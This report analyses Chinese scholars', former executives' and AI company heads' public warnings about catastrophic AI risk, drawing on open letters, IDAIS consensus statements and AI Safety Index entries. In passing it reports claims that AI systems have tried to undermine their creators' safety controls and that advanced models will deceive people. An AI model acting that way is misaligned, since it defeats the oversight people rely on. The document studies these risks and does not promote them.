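# Why Chinese academics and former executives speak more freely about AI catastrophe than sitting CEOs

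## The people, the institutions and what counts as a warning

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that scientists and public figures were invited to sign. It calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zhang Ya-Qin, who was president of Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, until October 2019, signed it when he was a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Five of the first fifty signatories listed then ran Western companies that build AI models: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. None of the fifty ran a Chinese company of that kind, and the closest to one was Alvin Wang Graylin, then China president of HTC,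 a Taiwanese maker of phones and headsets.

The fifty names are only part of the list, which had more than 370 signatories at launch (TechNode, 2023). The three Chinese experts TechNode singled out were all academics: Zhang, his Tsinghua colleague Xianyuan Zhan, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The highlights in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* include executives from five American and British AI developers and, for China, "AI professors from Chinese universities". However, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, write of Chinese "industry leaders" among the signatories. The contrast is therefore one of degree, and the exact signature counts matter.

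In this report, catastrophic risk means the possibility that AI causes mass death or lasting damage to society, either because people misuse it or because they lose control of it. Extinction risk is the narrower possibility that AI ends the human species. Many of the speakers prefer the phrase "existential risk", which covers extinction as well as permanent collapse or disempowerment, in which humanity survives but no longer decides its own future.

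### The scholars and the company heads

Five people represent the outspoken side. Zhang Ya-Qin has the longest business career of the five. He spent sixteen years at Microsoft and five at Baidu, where the divisions he ran included autonomous driving and cloud computing, according to Tsinghua University's profile *Ya-Qin Zhang*. He now directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science), is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its College of AI. Xue Lan, a policy scholar who advises the State Council, China's cabinet, is dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College and its Institute for AI International Governance, according to Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese affairs. Zeng Yi is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and directs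 the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Zhang Hongjiang once ran the software company Kingsoft and is now a venture partner at the investment firm Source Code Capital, according to TMTPost's *World Models Are Now a Strategic Battleground, Says Zhang Hongjiang*.

Only two of the five are former executives, and neither ran a company like today's DeepSeek or Moonshot. Zhang Ya-Qin was Baidu's president under its chief executive, Robin Li. He kept a tie to the industry after leaving. According to the Tsinghua profile, he is also chairman of the alliance around Apollo, Baidu's open platform for self-driving cars. Yao, Xue and Zeng made their names as academics. Comparing them with company heads means comparing people who differ in many ways besides their present jobs.

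The companies are eight developers of large AI models: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance, Moonshot and MiniMax. Liang Wenfeng is founder and chief executive of DeepSeek (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming) heads Alibaba, according to its results for the September quarter (Alibaba, 2026). Zhang Peng is chief executive of Z.ai. Founders have also led four of the other companies, Robin Li at Baidu, Pony Ma at Tencent, Yang Zhilin at Moonshot and Yan Junjie at MiniMax.

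"Sitting CEO" here means a person who now runs a company that develops AI models, whatever their exact title. The definition is broad because the title alone may not identify who runs ByteDance. Liang Rubo was chief executive in September 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature* (2026). But City News Service's *ByteDance Poised to Release AI Agent Beyond Mobile Assistant* reports that the founder, Zhang Yiming, told the company's AI staff about a forthcoming agent and a plan to invest up to US$70 billion over three years.

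### Four steps of warning

Almost everyone in Chinese AI says something about safety, but they differ in how bad an outcome they are willing to name. Their statements fall into four levels of severity.

1. General talk of "safe and controllable" AI. At a forum in Changsha on 9 November 2026, Zhang Peng named safety governance as the last of four tasks on the way to general AI. In the summary by 王, 何 and colleagues (2026), in *张鹏：AI大模型正加速迈向具备泛化能力的通用智能*, he proposed to advance superintelligence and "superalignment" together and to write ethics and law into a model's value function.
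2. Named severe misuse. In June 2026 a group of Chinese and Western scientists warned that within a year groups with no government behind them and little technical skill would get hold of "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities". The wording is that of Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).
3. Loss of control, meaning a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Yao and Xue were among the authors of a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems", a passage that Singer and colleagues quote.
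4. Extinction, or a call to stop. The sentence that Zhang Ya-Qin signed in 2023 is an example of a warning about extinction. For a call to stop there is Zeng Yi, who told an audience in Washington in April 2026 that "we should stop superintelligence", according to the transcript that Pekingnology published.

The borders between steps need some judgement. Superalignment means keeping systems far more capable than people in line with human intentions, and nobody would need it if control were guaranteed. But Zhang Peng, in this talk, named no harm that would follow if the effort failed, so the remark stays at step one. The same goes for much official language. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun promised in September 2026 to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" and spoke of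 safeguards against its "getting out of control". That comes close to step three but doesn't describe a system that people cannot shut down.

A safety framework published in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, did not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The regulator's 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence to the scenario, according to NDTV's *Explained*, and an expert commentary on its website went as far as mentioning risks to human survival. A chief executive who talked about loss of control would be repeating, in outline, something the regulator had already published, so it is hard to attribute executives' silence to an official taboo on the subject itself.

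Step four is more delicate. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that when American AI executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, China's foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering" and the state newspaper *Global Times* of a "Cold War playbook". Yet seven months earlier another state newspaper, *China Daily*, had printed *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview in which Zeng Yi discussed the open letter for a prohibition on superintelligence. It was subtitled "Better slow than sorry" and carried a note that the views were not necessarily the paper's own. Extinction and a call to stop share a step because both raise the question of whether companies should build their most ambitious product at all. They are still separate claims, since Altman and Amodei ranked extinction with nuclear war and went on training models.

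Whether someone signed a text or spoke in their own words also matters. A signatory accepts wording that others drafted and stands out less among the other signatories. The wording of a speech is harder to explain away.

### Track 2 dialogues

Many of the strongest Chinese statements come out of Track 2 dialogues, in which scholars and other private individuals from different countries meet instead of officials. Diplomats call official talks Track 1. Track 2 participants do not commit their governments, so they can agree on positions that no ministry has adopted. Governments can let them test an idea first and ignore the result if they dislike it.

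The main example in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley convened the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England. Meetings in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London followed. In London the participants spent three days discussing and drafting a consensus statement, which they signed. The scientists' warning about cyberattacks comes from that meeting.

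The word "private" fits Chinese academics only loosely. University presidents in China are generally Communist Party officials, as Singer and colleagues point out, and policy ideas often reach the leadership mainly through academics. In February 2025 several of these scholars also gained a more formal platform, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that represents the country in talks on AI safety. Its leaders have credibly claimed government support, though its exact relationship to the state remains unclear.

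### What could explain the difference

The simplest possible explanation is role, meaning what a person's job entitles and expects them to say, and whom listeners think they speak for. The IDAIS organisers' list of signatories, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, gives Zhang Ya-Qin's two Tsinghua posts first, then "Former President, Baidu". He has the authority of someone who has worked inside the industry, but nobody takes his signature for Baidu's. If role explains the difference, the same person should speak more freely after leaving a company and more cautiously after joining one, even if their money and institutional backing don't change. If executives keep saying the same things after they leave, the explanation is wrong.

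Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the extinction statement while they were chief executives, so the job alone does not keep a person quiet. Any effect the job has in China must depend on what people there expect of the head of a technology company.

Institutional cover is the protection a speaker gets because a university, academy or approved forum stands behind the speech. Zeng Yi made the remark about stopping superintelligence at a public meeting on Capitol Hill, which Senator Bernie Sanders chaired and where Xue Lan also spoke. Two weeks later Tsinghua published a report of the meeting, *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), on its own website. A professor who might fear trouble over a warning in Washington can point to that report. If institutional cover explains who speaks freely, scholars at minor institutions should give fewer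 warnings, and a chief executive should say more inside an approved forum than outside it. This explanation would be less plausible if retired executives with no institution behind them spoke as strongly as Yao, or if company heads on the same platform as Yao kept to step one.

However, eminent people have protection of their own. Xi Jinping has sent Yao a public letter praising his scientific work. Yao might be able to speak as freely wherever he worked, in which case Tsinghua's backing would explain less than it seems to.

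Another possible explanation is commercial exposure, meaning what a speaker's company could lose in customers, investment, approvals or standing because of what the speaker says. Eddie Wu's exposure is high. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53% in the September quarter of 2026, and if he gave a warning, he would be calling the technology his customers are buying dangerous. But a warning doesn't necessarily drive investors away. Thorbecke notes that Anthropic flagged existential dangers to investors in the prospectus for its share offering, so anyone who relies on this explanation has to say what a Chinese company would lose that an American one would not.

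If exposure explains who speaks freely, people with more to lose should say less. Heads of companies with few customers and no pending approvals should speak more freely than the head of Alibaba, and investors should be careful even when they hold no company post. Zhang Hongjiang, a venture partner, is a test of the prediction about investors. If he has warned as strongly as a professor with no stake in the industry, that kind of exposure does not silence people.

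In most cases, the three explanations are hard to distinguish because a typical professor has an academic's role, a university's protection and little to lose commercially, while a typical chief executive has none of these. Only people with mixed positions make it possible to separate the explanations. The most important is Zhang Peng, who runs a company that grew out of Tsinghua's computer science department in 2019 and has signed two of the strongest statements.

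Two other explanations don't depend on how freely each group can speak. The groups may simply believe different things. Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to meet the "type of risk" that American developers debate. Or only one group may be asked. IDAIS began as a gathering of "leading AI scientists", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), so chief executives may not have signed its statements because they were never invited.

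## What the scholars and former executives have said and signed

Since 2023, Chinese scholars have signed open letters and the consensus statements of the IDAIS meetings. Some have also warned about AI in speeches and interviews. Their speeches are often milder than the texts they signed, though Zeng Yi is the main exception.

### The open letters

Zeng signed the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, two months before the *Statement on AI Risk*, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The letter called for a temporary stop, so it belongs at step four. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit. It compiled the memo to show that China wants to coordinate on AI, so it tends to quote the stronger statements.

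Besides Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng, the first fifty names under the *Statement on AI Risk* include two people at mainland Chinese institutions. The Center for AI Safety lists them as Xianyuan Zhan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua, and Jianyi Zhang, a professor at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. TechNode's report at the launch doesn't mention Jianyi Zhang, so he may have signed later. There may be other mainland signatories further down the list. Neither Andrew Yao nor Xue Lan is among the first fifty. All four mainland signatories endorsed a step-four sentence, but it puts no duty on any company or government, so signing it commits them to very little.

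Zhan did not have Yao's fame to protect him when he signed in 2023. He was later among the first to sign the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for international limits on AI, and its *Individual Signatories* page lists him as an associate professor. The 2023 signature evidently did not block his promotion, though one case can't prove that junior scholars run no risk.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, is much more demanding. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its introduction mentions human extinction among the concerns behind it. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin both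 signed, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. The statement is at step four on both counts because it refers to extinction and calls for a stop.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had collected almost 65,000 signatures by the end of that month. The total has since reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Many signatories are members of the public, so the total doesn't measure expert opinion. In the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the organisers also accused technology companies of pursuing potentially dangerous technology without guardrails or broad public consent. A chief executive who signed would be joining a campaign against the business he runs, while a professor could sign without much awkwardness.

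Chinese scholars have also backed narrower appeals. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, signed the red lines call, as did Liang Zheng, vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Yao and Zeng signed the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which covers the dangers of combining AI with the life sciences. The statement's organisers noted that affiliations were listed for identification only and did not imply institutional endorsement.

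### What the five dialogues asked for

According to a Chinese-language account by Tsinghua University, more than twenty scientists and governance experts attended the first IDAIS meeting near Oxford on 18–20 October 2023, and some of them signed a statement. The signatories wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades" and saw a serious risk that future systems would escape human control altogether.

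In the full text, which CHAI published, the signatories asked governments to make developers register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and submit to independent audits. If a system crossed an agreed red line, its operators would have to shut it down at once, along with all its copies. The signatories also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budget on safety.

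The statement does not contain the word "extinction". However, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (FAR.AI Staff, 2023), from the non-profit that organised the meeting, lists "human extinction" among the worst cases the meeting was meant to prevent. Since existential risk is the wider term, the Oxford statement fits step three slightly better than step four.

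The participants went further in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, writing that AI could pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", as quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, they also proposed banning the development of AI that can copy or improve itself without human help, seek power or deceive its creators, as well as AI that enables people to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. The Beijing statement belongs at step four because it calls for a whole class of systems not to be built, even though the ban would probably not have affected most commercial AI in 2024.

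The Venice meeting of 5–8 September 2024 was about institutions. The participants agreed that misuse or loss of control could be catastrophic for all humanity and that the science needed to control such systems did not yet exist, according to Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024). This is step three. Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) sets out what they wanted:

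- international agreements and authorities for AI emergencies
- "safety assurance frameworks", under which developers guarantee the safety of their models
- more money for safety research and for ways of checking what developers and states claim

The second demand would constrain companies the most. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, printed in Noema, calls for developers of the most advanced models to be required to demonstrate to their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines from Beijing. One suggested penalty was making market access depend on compliance with global standards.

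At the fourth meeting, held in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists declared that some AI systems had already shown both the ability and the propensity to undermine their creators' efforts at safety and control. They asked for mandatory safety evaluations, monitoring before and after release, and an international body to coordinate on red lines that outsiders could verify. This repeats step three, but with a claim about present systems instead of a forecast.

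The London statement of April 2026 is mainly about people misusing AI. The signatories warned of cyberattacks within a year and expected AI to give dangerous biological capabilities to people who now lack them, possibly including the ability to design pathogens worse than any in nature. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds at which a model must be tested and its release delayed, and to write these into a legal compact rather than rely on voluntary promises. They thought such delays particularly important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers cannot recall. The statement mentions loss of control only near the end, as one of the "broader set of risks ahead". The full text is in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

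On the scale, the dialogues peaked in Beijing in 2024 and ended lower than they began. The choice of topic is a more likely reason than the scientists having calmed down, since Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed in London six months after the *Statement on Superintelligence* came out with their names on it. The topic was cyberattacks by criminals and terrorists, a threat that Washington and Beijing share and can discuss without first agreeing on whether superintelligence is coming.

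### Who signed the dialogues

The table classifies signatories by the post beside each name in the IDAIS lists. Anyone with both a company and a university post counts under companies. The three columns after "mainland China" divide only the mainland signatories.

| Meeting | All signatories | Mainland China | Universities and research institutes | Companies | Others | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
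| Oxford, October 2023 | 19 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 11 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 15 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| London, April 2026 | – | at least 2 | at least 2 | – | – | 2 |

The figures in the London row are minimums, based on Tsinghua University naming Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin as signatories. The Venice figure may be one too low, because Zhang Ya-Qin is not on the list even though he helped convene that meeting and Tsinghua says he joined its appeal.

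People from mainland China gave 43 signatures across the first four meetings. Thirty came from universities and research institutes, and seven came from companies. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, gave three of the other six. The rest came from two staff members of a government think tank and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. If Concordia is counted as a company, the company total is eight.

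Zhang Hongjiang is harder to classify. He signed in Oxford, Beijing and Venice as founding chairman of BAAI, and the table lists him under research institutes, but he is also a venture investor. Counting him as a businessman would raise the company total from seven to ten, but academics would still have a large majority.

The 43 signatures come from only 25 people. Yao signed all four statements, and Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Xue, Fu and Zhang Hongjiang each signed three, so these six account for 19 of the signatures. The lists are not a poll of Chinese computer scientists.

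The seven company signatures came from six people, because Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI, signed twice. The others include Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the AI company StepFun. Only one of the six, Zhang Peng of Z.ai, was running one of the eight large developers.

Other executives heard the arguments without signing. On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. They also met senior executives of Chinese technology companies in Shanghai. On both occasions the executives joined after the scientists had finished the text, so Lee's absence from the Beijing list isn't evidence that he refused to sign. The same is true of the others at the meeting.

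### What they say in their own words

Zhang Ya-Qin's speeches are milder than the statements he has signed. At the China Development Forum in Beijing on 24 March 2024, he proposed that AI developers put 10 percent of their funds into studying risk, Yicai reported. Five months earlier he had signed the Oxford statement, which demanded a third of research and development spending for that work. The two percentages have different bases, but the difference would still matter to a company.

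He also told the forum that the risk from AI models was still manageable. Less than two weeks before, he had signed the Beijing statement about existential risks within our lifetimes. These two positions are compatible, because a danger can be manageable now and grow later, and Zhang did predict growth. He described three layers of risk:

1. Software, where models produce errors and false information.
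2. The physical and biological world, once AI runs robots and drones or connects to the human brain.
3. Economic, financial and military systems that use AI extensively.

He expected the risk to rise rapidly as AI moved beyond software, but he named no catastrophe, so the speech reaches step two at most. In CGTN's *AI safety and responsibility above all else*, a short video from China's English-language state broadcaster, he wanted nations to put AI safety above all technical and industrial advances. That is a strong demand, but he again named no harm, so the video stays at step one. Since 2024, he has given his stronger warnings by adding his signature in Shanghai, on the *Statement on Superintelligence* and in London.

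Yao's language has become sharper. In the press release after the Oxford meeting, he said only that he hoped the world would "work together as a global community to ensure the safe progress of AI". In June 2025 he warned that large models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough, and he called for attention to "existential risks". MIRI quotes both remarks from the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper. A month later he signed the Shanghai statement, which is about deception, so his speech and his signature are both at step three.

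Zeng says the same thing in speeches as in petitions. He told the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of "causing the extinction of humankind" in both the short and the long term. On the long term, he argued that nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect people, and that finding one might take decades. In an interview with Concordia AI in March 2024, he compared how a superintelligence would see humans to how humans see ants. At Senator Sanders's event in Washington, which Tsinghua dates to 30 April 2026 and MIRI to 29 April, he said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough, and no practical method for doing so.

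On 4 July 2026, at the World Peace Forum in Beijing, he repeated the warning he had given in New York three years earlier. The Chinese news site Guancha took its headline from the speech: *“AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在”* (2026), or "The risk that AI will replace humanity and cause human extinction has always existed". According to Guancha, he said this was because people had not yet found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses. He added that no AI would ever be completely safe, however its makers built it, and concluded that people should never let AI make decisions for them. Guancha introduced him as a chair professor at Renmin University and head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and did not mention the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

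In Washington, Sanders asked Xue Lan whether the world had come together to address the threat from AI. Xue replied that it was trying, but that the efforts were fragmented and not effective enough. He blamed uncertainty about the risks, technology that moves faster than the rules, and geopolitics that keeps the major AI countries apart. Tsinghua University published the transcript.

The rest of his answers were about policy. He explained that China's regulators act quickly and correct their rules later, and that they avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, unless the public is in clear danger. He called AI "a transformative change that we must try our best to learn how to embrace". He used the word "frightening" to describe a world in which a few countries and companies own the most powerful tools and everyone else has nothing.

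Tsinghua University's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) presents the event as a joint warning and lists uncontrollable AI among the points on which all four speakers agreed. Xue made no such claim in his published answers to Sanders. MIRI also says that he, Yao and Zeng are concerned about the "deadly potential" of superhuman AI, but the only remark of his that it quotes is about fragmented agreements. The statements he signed are at steps three and four, while his remarks in Washington were at step one, or perhaps a little above it.

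### Chinese and English versions

Some evidence supports the suspicion that Chinese scholars voice their alarm only to foreigners. American organisations published the open letters, in English. Zeng's speeches at the United Nations and in Washington were also for audiences abroad.

The dialogues' statements, by contrast, exist in both languages, and the Chinese versions are not softer. In the English text, the Oxford signatories believed that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, but the Chinese text that CHAI published with it uses 将, "will". The London statement ends in English with "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake", whereas the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. These may be translation errors, but anyone softening the Chinese would have changed the "will" and the tens of millions first.

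Tsinghua put the Oxford, Venice and London appeals on its website in Chinese, along with the 2024 *Science* article on extreme AI risks that Zhang Ya-Qin, Yao and Xue helped write. Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024) included a full translation of the article within a week of its publication. A university website has a small readership, so Zeng's speech at the World Peace Forum is better evidence of what a scholar can tell the Chinese public. A news site ran the speech under a headline about extinction, and the large portal Sina carried the article.

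The state newspaper *Global Times* had already published his Security Council speech, which warned of extinction. MIRI cites that text, dated 19 July 2023. In September 2026, the same newspaper attacked the American executives' call for a slower pace. Its editors had been willing to print a Chinese scientist's warning of extinction, so they probably objected to who was asking for the slowdown, and why.

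### The doubters are missing

None of the scholars in this record dismisses the danger outright. Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue come closest to reassurance. Zhang said the risk was still manageable and Xue spoke of learning to embrace AI, but both have signed far stronger statements about the danger. Others at Tsinghua mention existential risk in passing. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the university's Center for International Security and Strategy, argued in April 2025 that China and the United States should build trust to address that risk.

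This agreement partly reflects how people came to be on the record. Petitions collect the names of people who agree with them, and the organisers of dialogues on extreme risks invite people who take those risks seriously. A Chinese professor who thinks extinction is a fantasy would not appear on any of these lists. The record therefore shows that some Chinese academics warn of catastrophe publicly, repeatedly and in Chinese, but not what most Chinese academics believe. In a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues (2025) trace Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. The group has since gained considerable standing, but the same half-dozen names still lead the lists.

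## What the sitting heads of Chinese AI companies have said

Of the eight company heads, only Zhang Peng of Z.ai signed any of the first four IDAIS statements. The other seven may still have warned of catastrophe in speeches or interviews. The Future of Life Institute, which is behind the *Statement on Superintelligence*, comes closest to checking these systematically, through the safety grades it gives AI companies about twice a year.

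### What the Index counts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2025, covers seven companies, of which two, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai), are Chinese. One of its 33 indicators, "Extreme-Risk Transparency & Engagement", measures whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge that AI could cause a catastrophe and share evidence about the danger with outsiders. It also covers how frequent, specific and prominent their statements are.

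The indicator's definition of catastrophe includes existential risk, mass casualties and society-wide disruption. Any statement at step three or four would count, and so would the more serious warnings of misuse at step two, but general promises of "safe and controllable" AI would not.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) counts official blogs, testimony, interviews and signed statements as evidence of leaders' public warnings. It excludes technical papers, safety frameworks and model cards (the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and limits) because the institute assesses them elsewhere. The Index credits Alibaba Cloud with disclosing more than its peers about how prone its models are to misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what their makers intended. Alibaba's engineers can therefore publish findings on a problem close to loss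 of control without affecting what the Index records about their leaders' warnings.

A panel of outside experts grades the indicator only as part of a wider domain, information sharing, which also includes incident reports and the standing instructions that developers give their models. In summer 2025, DeepSeek got an F in that domain and Zhipu got a D, as did Meta. These grades don't measure outspokenness, so the short written entry on each company is more useful.

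### Three companies in three editions

The Future of Life Institute wrote in summer 2025 that DeepSeek and its leadership "do not discuss extreme risks from AI". It noted that Liang Wenfeng rarely speaks in public. This may not be entirely his choice, since Reuters had reported that Beijing told the company not to talk to the media without approval. Because Liang says so little about any subject, his silence on catastrophe is poor evidence of what he believes.

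In the winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek more credit, describing its researchers and policy teams as "increasingly engaging with the topic of existential risks". Its two examples don't quite support this, because neither, as the institute describes them, was about extinction or loss of control. One was a warning by the researcher Chen Deli about jobs and social upheaval, and the other was a talk on ethical guardrails by the company's head of AI governance. In the summer 2026 edition, the institute changed "increasingly" to "a little more" and added no new example. It also kept the sentence about the leadership's silence, so none of the three editions contains a warning from Liang himself.

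Alibaba Cloud first appears in the winter 2025 edition. In a one-sentence entry, the Future of Life Institute wrote that the company's communications and leadership "rarely engage with the subject publicly", and it repeated the sentence word for word in summer 2026. "Rarely" implies that they sometimes do, but the entry gives no examples. It also doesn't name Eddie Wu or cite a source, so it is hard to know how thoroughly the institute searched.

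Z.ai is the exception. As early as summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute noted that the company's leaders had acknowledged extreme risks, although its official communications did not mention them. The chief scientist, Tang Jie, had signed the 2024 Venice statement, and the chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed the Beijing one. In its winter edition, the institute added that Zhang had signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a conditional ban on superintelligence. In summer 2026, the institute reported nothing new about either man and still found no mention of extreme risks in the company's communications.

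None of the Future of Life Institute's three entries records a Chinese leader dismissing the danger. The institute does record dismissals when it finds them. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, has argued that warnings about extreme risks are often "distraction tactics", and the institute quotes him at some length. For DeepSeek and Alibaba, it mostly found no comment.

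A leader's warnings are also a poor guide to how carefully the company behaves. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute told Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, to publish the safety framework it had promised at an international AI summit in Seoul. A year later, the institute reported that the company still hadn't published one. The institute also told Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, whose leaders differ greatly in what they have signed, that leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity". Of the three, only DeepSeek failed the institute's overall assessment in 2026. xAI also failed, though its founder, Elon Musk, has warned for years that AI could kill everyone.

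### How far to trust these findings

In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute warned that its research for the indicator on leaders' statements had followed no formal structure, and that the results were incomplete and probably leaned towards whatever the media had covered most. The summer 2026 edition no longer includes this warning in its description of the indicator, but most of its text on the Chinese companies comes from earlier editions, so the warning should still apply.

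Another weakness, which the institute acknowledged, is that language barriers could affect its assessment of sources that are not in English. Its summer 2025 entry on Zhipu links to five sources, one of them a Chinese news report on a speech by Zhang Peng. The entry on DeepSeek links only to Reuters, while Anthropic's has about a dozen links. If a chief executive raised loss of control in Chinese at an industry forum in Hangzhou, the institute could easily miss it, whereas its researchers can find Dario Amodei's interviews with little effort.

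The Future of Life Institute makes at least one mistake. It describes Zhang Peng as the only industry representative among the Chinese scientists who signed the Beijing statement, but the organisers' list has four mainland signatories with company posts. The error makes the rest of Chinese industry look quieter than it was, as one would expect if the researchers relied on a few English-language accounts.

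The institute also organised the letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, then recorded Zhang's signature as evidence of his company's engagement with extreme risk. A chief executive who sincerely thought the danger remote would look worse on this indicator than one who signed. Leaving out the letter would change little here, because Zhang would still have the Beijing statement to his name and the Index would still list nothing for Liang or Wu.

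Zeng Yi, one of the most outspoken scholars in China, is on the panel that graded companies for the summer 2026 edition, including China's quieter ones. His knowledge of the Chinese debate should help, but the panel works mainly from evidence that others collect.

The most serious gap is that the Index doesn't grade Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance, Moonshot or MiniMax, which make up most of the eight. It also leaves out SenseTime, the security company 360 and Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI. It would be wrong to apply the finding on Liang Wenfeng to Robin Li or Pony Ma.

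### What the companies say about safety

Chinese developers do discuss safety, but mostly problems that existing rules already cover. The Future of Life Institute lists DeepSeek among the drafters of a voluntary national standard on security requirements for generative AI. The standard covers training data, model safety and how to assess it, but does not mention the risks specific to the most advanced systems. Alibaba helped draft a binding standard that requires AI services to label the content they generate. In December 2024, Zhipu, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei joined a working group that sets security and data-sharing norms for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

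This is useful work on ordinary harms such as leaked data and unlabelled fakes. It belongs at step one of the four-step scale because none of it addresses severe misuse, let alone a system that people cannot shut down.

A set of voluntary commitments comes closer to addressing catastrophe. Seventeen Chinese companies signed the first version in December 2024, and five more had joined by the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. The signatories promise, among other things, to maintain safety teams, test their models and be open about how they work. The version released at the conference added promises to prevent "safety and security risks in frontier fields" and to assess more carefully how people might abuse AI in high-risk settings.

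The text does not define these frontier risks. The later version also omits the references to agents and to AI in robots and other physical machines, which had given the first version some technical content. Concordia AI found the companies' accounts of how they carry out the commitments rather generic. The abuse clause puts the document somewhere between steps one and two. It is also a pledge signed by companies, so it does not show what their chief executives would say on stage.

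Other speakers at the same conference were much more direct. Yu Xiaohui, who heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which evaluates AI safety and advises on policy, warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (step two). He said this in the session at which the companies' milder text came out. Zheng Nanning, a former university president who had briefed the Politburo on AI three months earlier, argued that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control" (step three).

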